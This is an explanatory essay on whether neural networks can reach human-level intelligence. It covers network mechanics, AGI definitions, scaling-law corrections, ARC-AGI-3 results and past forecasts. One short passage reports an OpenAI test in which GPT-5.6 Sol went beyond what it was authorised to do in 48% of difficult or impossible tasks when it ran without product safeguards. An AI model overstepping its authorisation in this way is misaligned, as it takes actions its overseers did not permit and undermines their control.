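# Can neural networks reach human-level intelligence, and does resembling the brain help?

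## What exactly is in dispute?

An artificial neural network is a computer system made of many simple units joined by weighted links, a design loosely based on nerve cells and the synapses that connect them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks, as do most systems that recognise faces or translate between languages. Since the 1950s, researchers have argued over whether neural networks can reach human-level intelligence and whether making them more like the human brain would help. For now, human-level intelligence can mean the ability to do and learn roughly the range of cognitive tasks that people can. Each of these two questions involves several claims, and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the others.

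### How the networks work

A unit takes in numbers from other units and multiplies each one by the weight of the link it arrived on. It adds up the products and puts the total through a nonlinear function, one whose graph is not a straight line. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the output is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The function f may compress the total to between 0 and 1, or hold the output at zero until the total passes a threshold. For example, a unit might have a threshold of 1, no constant, and inputs of 1 and 0.5. With weights of 2 and −1, the total is 1.5 and the unit switches on. If the second weight changes to −3, the total falls to 0.5 and the unit stays off.

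Units sit in layers. An input layer receives the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, one or more hidden layers transform it, and an output layer gives the answer. In a feed-forward network, signals travel only in that direction. A recurrent network also has links back to earlier layers, which give it a form of short-term memory. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out that what a network can do depends mainly on its weights, since all the units compute much the same function.

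Training sets those weights. They start as random numbers, and a formula called the loss measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much a slight change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It does this by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output, layer by layer. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over many batches of examples.

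The transformer is the network design behind most large language models (LLMs). It splits text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention scores how relevant the other tokens are to each token and mixes in information from them according to the scores. Developers first train an LLM to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task several times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed.

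A trained model can still learn a task from its input, without any change to its weights. If the input gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning. In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can keep track of intermediate results and do more computation on a hard problem.

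### Two schools and their history

Connectionism is the view that intelligence can be explained or built this way, without hand-written rules. Its old rival is symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. In the 1970s, for example, researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. That method leaves out any expertise the doctors cannot put into words, as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes.

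The two schools were closer at the start than this contrast suggests. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a kind of logic gate that fires when its inputs pass a threshold, and showed that networks of such gates could compute any logical function. Schoeman (2024), in *Epistemic Opacity*, a philosophy thesis on brains and neural networks, finds it ironic that connectionism's founding paper took neurons to stand for propositions. The 1943 model could not learn. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, which learned from experience by adjusting the strength of its connections, and the press forecast thinking machines.

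In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer networks could not compute some very simple functions. American funders lost interest, and symbolic AI dominated the following decade. Neural networks revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their group published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, and backpropagation gave researchers a practical way to train hidden layers. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 that such networks could not explain how people recombine ideas.

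The third wave owed less to psychology. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and developers then found that making these models bigger made them better. Schoeman reads the history as a drift from modelling the brain to engineering, and argues that the symbolic school's criticisms helped push networks that way. That is one author's reading, but it explains why the question of whether resembling the brain helps is awkward today. The field began as an attempt to model the brain, and its most successful products came from people who were mostly trying to build something that worked.

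### Claims that people run together

The arguments in this field turn on these claims:

- Some neural network, of whatever design and size, can reach human-level intelligence.
- Today's LLMs will reach it if developers keep scaling them, which means giving them more parameters (the adjustable weights), data and computation.
- Neural networks will fall short unless engineers join them to symbolic machinery, in a hybrid or "neurosymbolic" system.
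- Likeness to the brain matters, either because enough of it guarantees human-level intelligence, or because no system can do without it, or because it improves the odds.

An LLM is a neural network, so anyone who expects scaling LLMs to produce human-level AI must also accept that some neural network can reach that level. But someone can believe that neural networks will get there and still doubt that scaling LLMs is enough. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has spent decades on neural networks and says that scaling LLMs will not produce human-level AI. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, is also a neural network, but it predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of the next word or pixel. Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, told interviewers that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that the field has returned to an age of research.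 Both men could remain confident in neural networks even if LLMs stopped improving.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, takes the other side of the scaling question. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him in 2026 as putting himself "70 to 80% there". In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the scaling laws are empirical observations and may stop holding, as Moore's law did for computer chips. His objection is to a forecast, whereas a claim about what some neural network *can* do needs either a proof of impossibility or a working example.

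The claim about hybrids is harder to state precisely, because it has become less clear what counts as a neural network. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's model played unfamiliar puzzle games in a set-up that let it run code. The model wrote search algorithms and planners for each game, including a maze solver to which it later added rules for combat. A defender of hybrids can point out that symbolic programs did part of the work. A defender of pure networks can reply that the network wrote those programs, much as a human programmer would, and that nobody built symbolic machinery into its design. The two sides agree about what happened but disagree about whether programs the network writes count as an addition to it.

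Whether resembling the brain is sufficient for human-level intelligence is a separate question from whether it is necessary. Someone may think that a faithful enough copy of a brain would be as intelligent as the original, and also that quite different machines could do as well. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reject necessity outright in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. In Johnson's account of their essay for the University of California, they hold that current LLMs already have general intelligence and that the human brain is only one form of cognitive architecture. If they are right about LLMs, close likeness to the brain cannot be necessary, unless LLMs turn out to be more brain-like than they look. Likeness could still be favourable, meaning that it makes human-level intelligence more probable. No single success or failure can refute that weaker claim.

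### Four ways to resemble a brain

"Brain-like" can refer to a network's units and wiring, its learning rule, its internal representations or its behaviour. A network can be very brain-like in one of these respects and much less so in another.

The oldest kind of likeness is in units and wiring. Schoeman lists the features that networks and brains share here: local units, links between many of them, and weights on those links that differ and can change. The list is correct but very coarse. Unlike the usual artificial unit, a living neuron sends timed electrical pulses and has its own internal chemistry. Every network since the perceptron also fits Schoeman's description, so likeness at this level of detail cannot explain why one network is more capable than another.

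The learning rule is a separate question from the wiring, since two systems with identical wiring could adjust their connections differently. Backpropagation needs an error signal for every connection, and neuroscientists have not settled whether the brain does anything equivalent. There is better evidence that some of reinforcement learning resembles the brain. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described the temporal difference learning algorithm in the 1980s, and researchers later recognised the same pattern in the brain's dopamine system, as Transformer recounts.

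Internal representations are the patterns of activity inside a system that stand for things. Two systems might differ in every part and still group words or images in similar ways. Researchers test for this by measuring brain alignment, which is how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity when the network and the brain receive the same input.

Similarity in behaviour is the easiest kind to observe. Johnson reports a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. But behaviour is poor evidence that resembling the brain leads to capability, because human-like performance is the outcome in question. Human-like behaviour also includes human mistakes, which a capable system need not make.

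Engineers copy selectively in other fields too. Schoeman's example is the East Gate Centre, a building that is ventilated on the same principle as a termite mound but shares almost nothing else with one. He argues that artificial networks similarly abstract one way of processing information from brains and leave the rest behind. The two camps disagree about whether the networks have abstracted the part that matters for intelligence.

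### What would count as human level?

Most of the recent literature uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which was defined from the start by comparison with the brain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who applied it to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can take over work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Later authors mostly compare machines with humans by ability rather than hardware, but they disagree about how to make the comparison.

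*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its scoring gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and seven points out of ten for reasoning about novel problems. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weights are one choice among many and that a total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% but could not store memories would still have a kind of amnesia. Newer models have since overtaken both GPT-4 and GPT-5.

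Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also use ten categories, including attention, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition. They propose comparing a system's score in each category with the scores of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, rather than adding up points. A system that scored above the human median in all ten might still fall well short of 100% on the Hendrycks scale, which requires mastery of every tested ability.

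The two groups also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and external search as workarounds that hide a missing memory, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. A chatbot with a good note-taking tool could therefore fail on memory under the first scheme and pass under the second.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) recounts that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, instead defined AGI in 2019 by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a large stock of existing skills is not enough. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmarks, now defines it as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". On its interactive games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with its developer's own memory features. With those features, it needed fewer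 actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals. The action count also leaves out the model's vast training before the games, which matters a good deal if the standard is how efficiently a system learns.

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition without meeting the psychological ones, or the reverse. A system with no lasting memory might still do most paid work if firms arranged the work around it, while a machine with the mind of one well-educated adult would not outperform specialists at their own jobs.

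In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions and under a scheme of graded capability levels. The economic verdict was left open because there wasn't enough evidence about jobs. Aguilera Briones was the only scorer and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so the skill-acquisition verdict in particular predates Astra's results. The finding that the verdict varies with the definition is more durable than the individual verdicts.

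Definitions vary in the same way in the public dispute over whether AGI has arrived. Chen and colleagues require broad competence at the level of individual humans, and argue that LLMs that pass Turing tests and solve olympiad problems have it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this redefines a term that had always required flexibility and transfer to new situations. Marcus had himself helped define the term as a co-author of the Hendrycks definition. In September 2026, Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived or nearly arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had specified a definition or a test.

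The definition of intelligence can also settle whether resembling the brain matters before anyone runs an experiment. Burnell and colleagues count only what a system accomplishes, not how, so whether resembling the brain helps remains a question for evidence. A definition that required human-like processes would automatically make some likeness to the mind or brain necessary. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the choice of definition depends on values, because calling one kind of intelligence more useful assumes a view about whom it should be useful to. An engineer who wants a working assistant can reasonably ignore how a network works, but a psychologist who wants a model of human thought cannot, and may judge the same network a failure.

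## How far have neural networks come, and how have predictions about them fared?

Neural networks can now do many things that well-informed critics said they could not, but they have also missed many of the dates their supporters set. Most of their progress since 2012 has come alongside enormous growth in network size, data and computation. Supporters of scaling expect that growth to continue until networks reach human-level intelligence.

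### The case for scaling

The best-known argument for this view comes from the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of research that general methods which exploit computation eventually beat the alternatives by a large margin. Sutton argues that because the price of computation has fallen exponentially, far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. The extra computation is useful to general methods but mostly not to handcrafted ones. Researchers tend to plan as though the amount available to them were fixed, which makes building in expert knowledge seem the obvious way to improve a program.

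Chess is one of Sutton's examples. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through huge numbers of positions on special hardware, whereas many researchers had expected the winning program to rely on human knowledge of the game. In speech recognition, systems that learned from large collections of recordings later overtook systems that relied on what linguists knew. Deep Blue was not a neural network, and Sutton's argument favours general methods of search and learning. It supports neural networks only so long as they remain the best way of turning computation into performance.

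Some researchers think Sutton overstated his case. Their counterexample in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) is Stockfish, the best chess program today, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. Sutton replied that the lesson still holds and that adding a handcrafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". He has since come to doubt LLMs, but his objection is to how they learn. His argument is also limited because past wins by general methods in chess and speech recognition do not show how far any one of them will go.

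Scaling laws try to put numbers on that. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. For each model they recorded the final loss, which here measures how improbable the model found the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. They then fitted a formula to the results:

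L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. They shrink as N and D grow, respectively. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

The constants Hoffmann's team published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure, then refitted the formula. The original program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the fitting stop too early. Its margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

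| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected fit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

With the corrected constants, the formula gives these losses for three models trained on 20 tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
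| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

The computation needed for training grows roughly with N times D, so each row needs about 100 times as much as the row above it. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by only 0.18. A loss of 2.530 is equivalent to guessing among about 12.6 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.955 to guessing among about 7.1. Even a perfect model would be guessing among about 6.2.

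The formula also shows why developers increase size and data together. An infinitely large model trained on 20 billion tokens would have no size penalty, but its loss would still be 2.173, worse than the 10-billion-parameter model's loss in the table. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for their large model, Chinchilla. The faulty fit implied about 70.

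The error also affects forecasts. Both sets of constants give a loss of 2.53 for the smallest model in the table. For the largest, which lies beyond the range of the original experiments, the faulty constants give 1.897 and the corrected ones 1.955. The difference is a third of the gain from the last hundredfold increase in computation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reanalysed the data and got nearly the same corrected constants, but found that more flexible statistical models predicted held-out losses better than the formula. The downward trend is well established, but the formula is an approximation and becomes riskier to use the further it is extended.

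A falling loss does not by itself show that a model is approaching human-level ability, so researchers have to test what the model can do. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens require little reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether an argument is correct, and a model raises the probability it gives the right token from 10% to 90%. Its reasoning has improved greatly, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.002. Better spelling and a better memory for names could lower the loss much more. No value of the loss marks human level either, because E measures how unpredictable text is, not how able its writers are. The formula also covers only pretraining, while recent models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning and long chains of thought.

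### Results in 2026

Scores have changed fastest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and have to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. By the launch in March 2026, people with no experience of the games had solved all 135 of them, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best AI model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. A later rescoring put the best launch result at 0.50%.

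These percentages measure how efficiently an AI finished levels compared with people, not the share of games it solved. At launch, ARC Prize took the number of actions that the second-best of ten first-time human players needed on each level, divided it by the AI's number, and squared the result, with a maximum of 100%. An AI that needed 100 actions where the person needed 10 would get 1% for that level. ARC Prize also planned to stop an AI after five times the human count, so any level it finished would earn at least 4%. A total below 1% therefore mostly means that the models failed to finish levels, rather than that they finished them slowly.

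By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. The previous record was 7.8%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's other score of 99.9%. Those two scores came from different harnesses (the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it remembers), so the like-for-like comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%.

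Memory explains most of the difference between Astra's two scores, and in these games it helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the fuller memory, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, including "none", while in the standard harness its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

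OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had raised the same issue in July. Its researchers were puzzled that Sol, which by their account had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, did so badly at the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% with both memory features on. François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. By that rule, 99.9% fairly measures what Astra can do in these games with its own memory, while 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

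A high score can still overstate how well a model performs on unfamiliar problems. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was trained after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, and found a far smaller improvement over its predecessor than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 worked out the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. His results also do not show whether Astra has the same weakness.

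OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a set of research-level mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. This is the developer's own figure. The problems are far beyond most educated adults, so Astra is well above ordinary human ability in mathematics. However, the problems have definite answers that a computer can check.

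METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in METR's collection, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half. The strongest models of 2026 have reached this point, so their exact horizons are uncertain.

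### Where the systems remain weak

An employer usually needs a system to succeed much more than half the time, and small error rates add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task without an error only about 37% of the time. Real models do better than this because they catch some of their mistakes, but accumulating errors can still make a model that is excellent at short problems unreliable at long ones.

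In a public statement quoted by R&D World, OpenAI's Greg Brockman concedes that the technology is "very jagged". He says it is superhuman at writing code but still can't do some basic things that people can. In an October 2025 talk, Gary Marcus gives examples, such as models that could not label the parts of an elephant or that drew five hands when someone asked for three. Newer models may have fixed those particular errors, but he attributes them to a structural problem: networks can fail when a task differs from their training data. Ning's results with Opus 5 are more recent evidence of the same kind.

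Reliability also includes staying within instructions. OpenAI tested whether its models go beyond what they were authorised to do when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it comes from one test that OpenAI designed and ran itself.

The gap with humans is clearer in physical work. *Future of AI Research*, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), judged that nobody could yet build a robot or other physically situated agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. The AAAI panel saw no intrinsic obstacle and thought that some or even most of the building blocks might already exist. But such an agent has to act in a real environment, and the panel argued that it can't learn how by passively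 reading text or watching video. The assessment is a year and a half old, but the results from games and mathematics don't bear on it directly, because those tests require no physical skill.

Open-ended research is harder to test, since researchers must first decide which questions are worth asking and often cannot check an answer quickly. Brockman says a physicist gave OpenAI's model a problem he had been working on for some time and had a solution 12 hours later, but there a person chose the problem. ARC Prize's games also have fixed goals, and the organisation is still considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has said that AGI is already here, made a similar distinction in an interview with Lex Fridman. He thought an AI agent could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like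 Nvidia at zero.

### Has human level already arrived?

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that LLMs already have general intelligence, and they do not think these weaknesses count against that claim. They use a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They do not require perfection or mastery of every field, because no individual person is good at everything. According to Johnson, they sort the evidence into tiers. The first includes adequate conversation and basic literacy, the second includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that LLMs have met the first two tiers and that few humans ever meet the third.

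Most of their replies to objections appeal to how we judge people. They argue that hallucination cannot rule out intelligence because humans have false memories, and that intelligence cannot depend on motor skill because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They answer the objection that LLMs need far more data than children do by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who reached the same level in one. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* also quotes them on how we recognise intelligence in other people: "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside anyone's head.

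Several philosophers disagreed in the comments on that article. Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He concluded that when we infer intelligence from a system's behaviour, we have to consider everything we know about how the system produces it. We know that other people have brains like ours and that engineers built LLMs in a very different way.

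The look-up table shows that good answers do not guarantee intelligence, but Chen and colleagues claim only that they are evidence of it. That evidence is weaker if a system could have stored the answers, so new problems are more informative than familiar ones. A month after Chen and colleagues published in *Nature*, the best available models scored below 1% on games that ordinary people could solve without instructions. Poor memory in the test software may have lowered the models' scores, as it did Sol's. Even so, the result was strong evidence that the LLMs of February 2026 lacked something most people have. Astra's results weaken the case that later models lack it too.

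Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. If controlling a body is a cognitive ability, their definition seems to include it. Will Conner objected to their treatment of agency. Chen and colleagues grant that LLMs do not form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner replied that forming new goals in new situations may be part of what makes intelligence general, and that the oracle analogy does not settle the matter.

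The ARC Prize founders are also unconvinced, but they base their doubts on tests. When the games came out, Chollet said that a true AGI should not need task-specific human guidance, since ordinary people manage without it. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on one familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra did not need that kind of help, but Mike Knoop, who co-founded the organisation with Chollet, still wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Marcus goes further and says that general intelligence may be the wrong aim for now. He favours specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules.

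The claim that neural networks have reached human-level intelligence is most convincing for conversation and for hard problems whose answers people can check. It is weakest for physical work and for projects in which the system has to choose its own goals. Chen and colleagues accept the claim mainly because they argue that intelligence doesn't require those missing abilities.

### How earlier predictions turned out

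In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Rosenblatt's perceptron to be the beginning of a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Minsky and Papert's proofs about single-layer networks showed that this forecast was wrong about the perceptron itself. For neural networks in general, the forecast was mostly too early. Networks can now see, talk and write, but this took about sixty years and required many layers and a way to train them. No accepted test would show whether any of them is conscious.

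Minsky and Papert made the opposite mistake in 1969. Their proofs were correct, but they wrongly suspected that adding layers would not help much. Researchers in symbolic AI also misjudged how soon progress would come. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Steven Pinker made a more specific case against neural networks in *The Blank Slate* (2002). He argued that human thought requires more structure than a generic, uniform network of neurons has. He thought such a network would struggle to tell an individual from its kind, build a thought out of parts, handle words like "all" and "some", embed one thought in another, or reason about categories. LLMs now handle ordinary examples of all of these, so Pinker's argument failed as a forecast of what neural networks could do. His claim about structure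 is harder to judge. The transformer is less uniform than the networks he was criticising, because attention lets it connect particular words to each other, but nobody built propositions or quantifiers into it.

Supporters of neural networks overreached as well. Marcus recalls in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that in the early 2010s Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio hoped deep networks might eliminate symbol manipulation entirely. Marcus is their opponent, and a hope is weaker than a forecast, but symbol manipulation has not gone away. Stockfish still searches a tree of moves, and Astra writes programs to help it play games. A more modest version of the hope has come true, since learning has replaced handwritten rules as the main way to build capable AI.

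In 2016, Hinton also said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Networks became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists after five years. Hinton's forecast was too early, and he also wrongly treated the job as a single task.

Marcus's record is mixed. In his 2022 *Nautilus* essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that scaling would not solve the core problems of neural networks. If the title meant that progress was about to stop, it was wrong, because GPT-4 came out the following year. He also predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming, and many users agreed when it came out in 2025, even though it scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale of human abilities.

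Marcus's claim that scaling alone will not solve the core problems is still open, partly because developers no longer rely only on scaling up pretraining. When reinforcement learning improves a model, supporters of neural networks can count that as a success for learning, while Marcus can say that pure scaling did not achieve it. His warning that networks may fail outside their training data has held up better than his essay's title, although the failures have become harder to find.

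One of ARC Prize's predictions proved wrong within six months. Before launching the games, ARC Prize expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI. It thought that even an AI that solved a game might need many more actions than a person to explore it. But Astra with its fuller memory needed, on average, 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize now reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize also expected the best ideas from custom harnesses to become standard features of the models, as happened with chain of thought. Retained reasoning and automatic summaries fit that expectation well.

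Some optimistic forecasts are not yet due. Brockman said in 2026 that AGI would arrive within a couple of years. He expects its abilities to remain uneven, but thinks it will be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. His forecast is more specific than many, since it leaves out physical work and sets a rough date. Marcus says he has been hearing promises of a solution "next year with a little bit more data" for a quarter of a century.

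### What researchers expected

Surveys show how much the standing of neural networks has changed. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose several. About 40% chose artificial neural networks, nearly half chose cognitive science, and fewer than a third chose whole-brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain. Because the question was only about contributing, the result does not show how many respondents thought neural networks would be enough.

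For its 2025 report, AAAI asked a question closer to the present dispute, which was how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. It received 475 responses. About 20% of respondents were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 53% were in North America. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought this outcome "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The headline mentions language models, but the question covered every current approach. It did not cover new kinds of neural network, so someone who expects a future network to reach human level could still have answered "very unlikely".

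AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less. Scientific American reports that a "vast majority" of members thought neural networks alone would not be enough, but gives no figure. The exact share can't be calculated from the published percentages, because the 38.2% includes anyone who answered 25%, which also implies that neural networks need some help.

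The result on symbolic techniques warrants caution. Only a little over 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions about reasoning, and 79% of those said the topic was relevant to their own research. People who study reasoning may know more about what it requires, but they may also be more attached to symbolic methods. It is also unclear what it would mean for half of a system to be symbolic, since respondents might have been thinking of lines of code, computing time or importance to the system's output.

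The AAAI survey took place before the large gains of 2026, and some respondents would probably be more optimistic today. But those gains do not show that the majority was wrong, because the survey asked about scaling existing approaches, and outsiders cannot tell how much of Astra's improvement came from greater scale rather than new training methods or better memory. A new survey would be more useful if it asked about each of these separately.

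## Is there anything a neural network cannot do in principle?

Some tasks are impossible for any neural network that runs on a digital computer, but nobody has proved that any human ability is among them. Proofs on this subject are easy to misread because "can do" may mean that suitable weights exist, that training can find them, or that training can find them with a realistic amount of data and computation. Suitable weights may exist that no training method can find, or finding them may take more data or computation than anyone could obtain.

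### What one perceptron cannot compute

The standard example of a network's limits is a function called exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A perceptron outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, its weights would have to meet all of these conditions:

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
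| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Because b is zero or negative, removing one b cannot lower the total, so w₁ + w₂ + b must also be above zero. That contradicts the last row, so no weights work and training cannot help.

Two hidden units solve the problem. The first, h₁, switches on when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is above zero, which happens when at least one input is 1. The second, h₂, switches on when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is above zero, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The output unit switches on when h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 is above zero.

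| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert's 1969 proofs covered more than XOR. XOR is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The perceptrons they studied had fixed detectors that each examined some of the inputs and fed their results to a single trainable unit. They proved that such a machine can compute parity only if at least one detector examines all the inputs.

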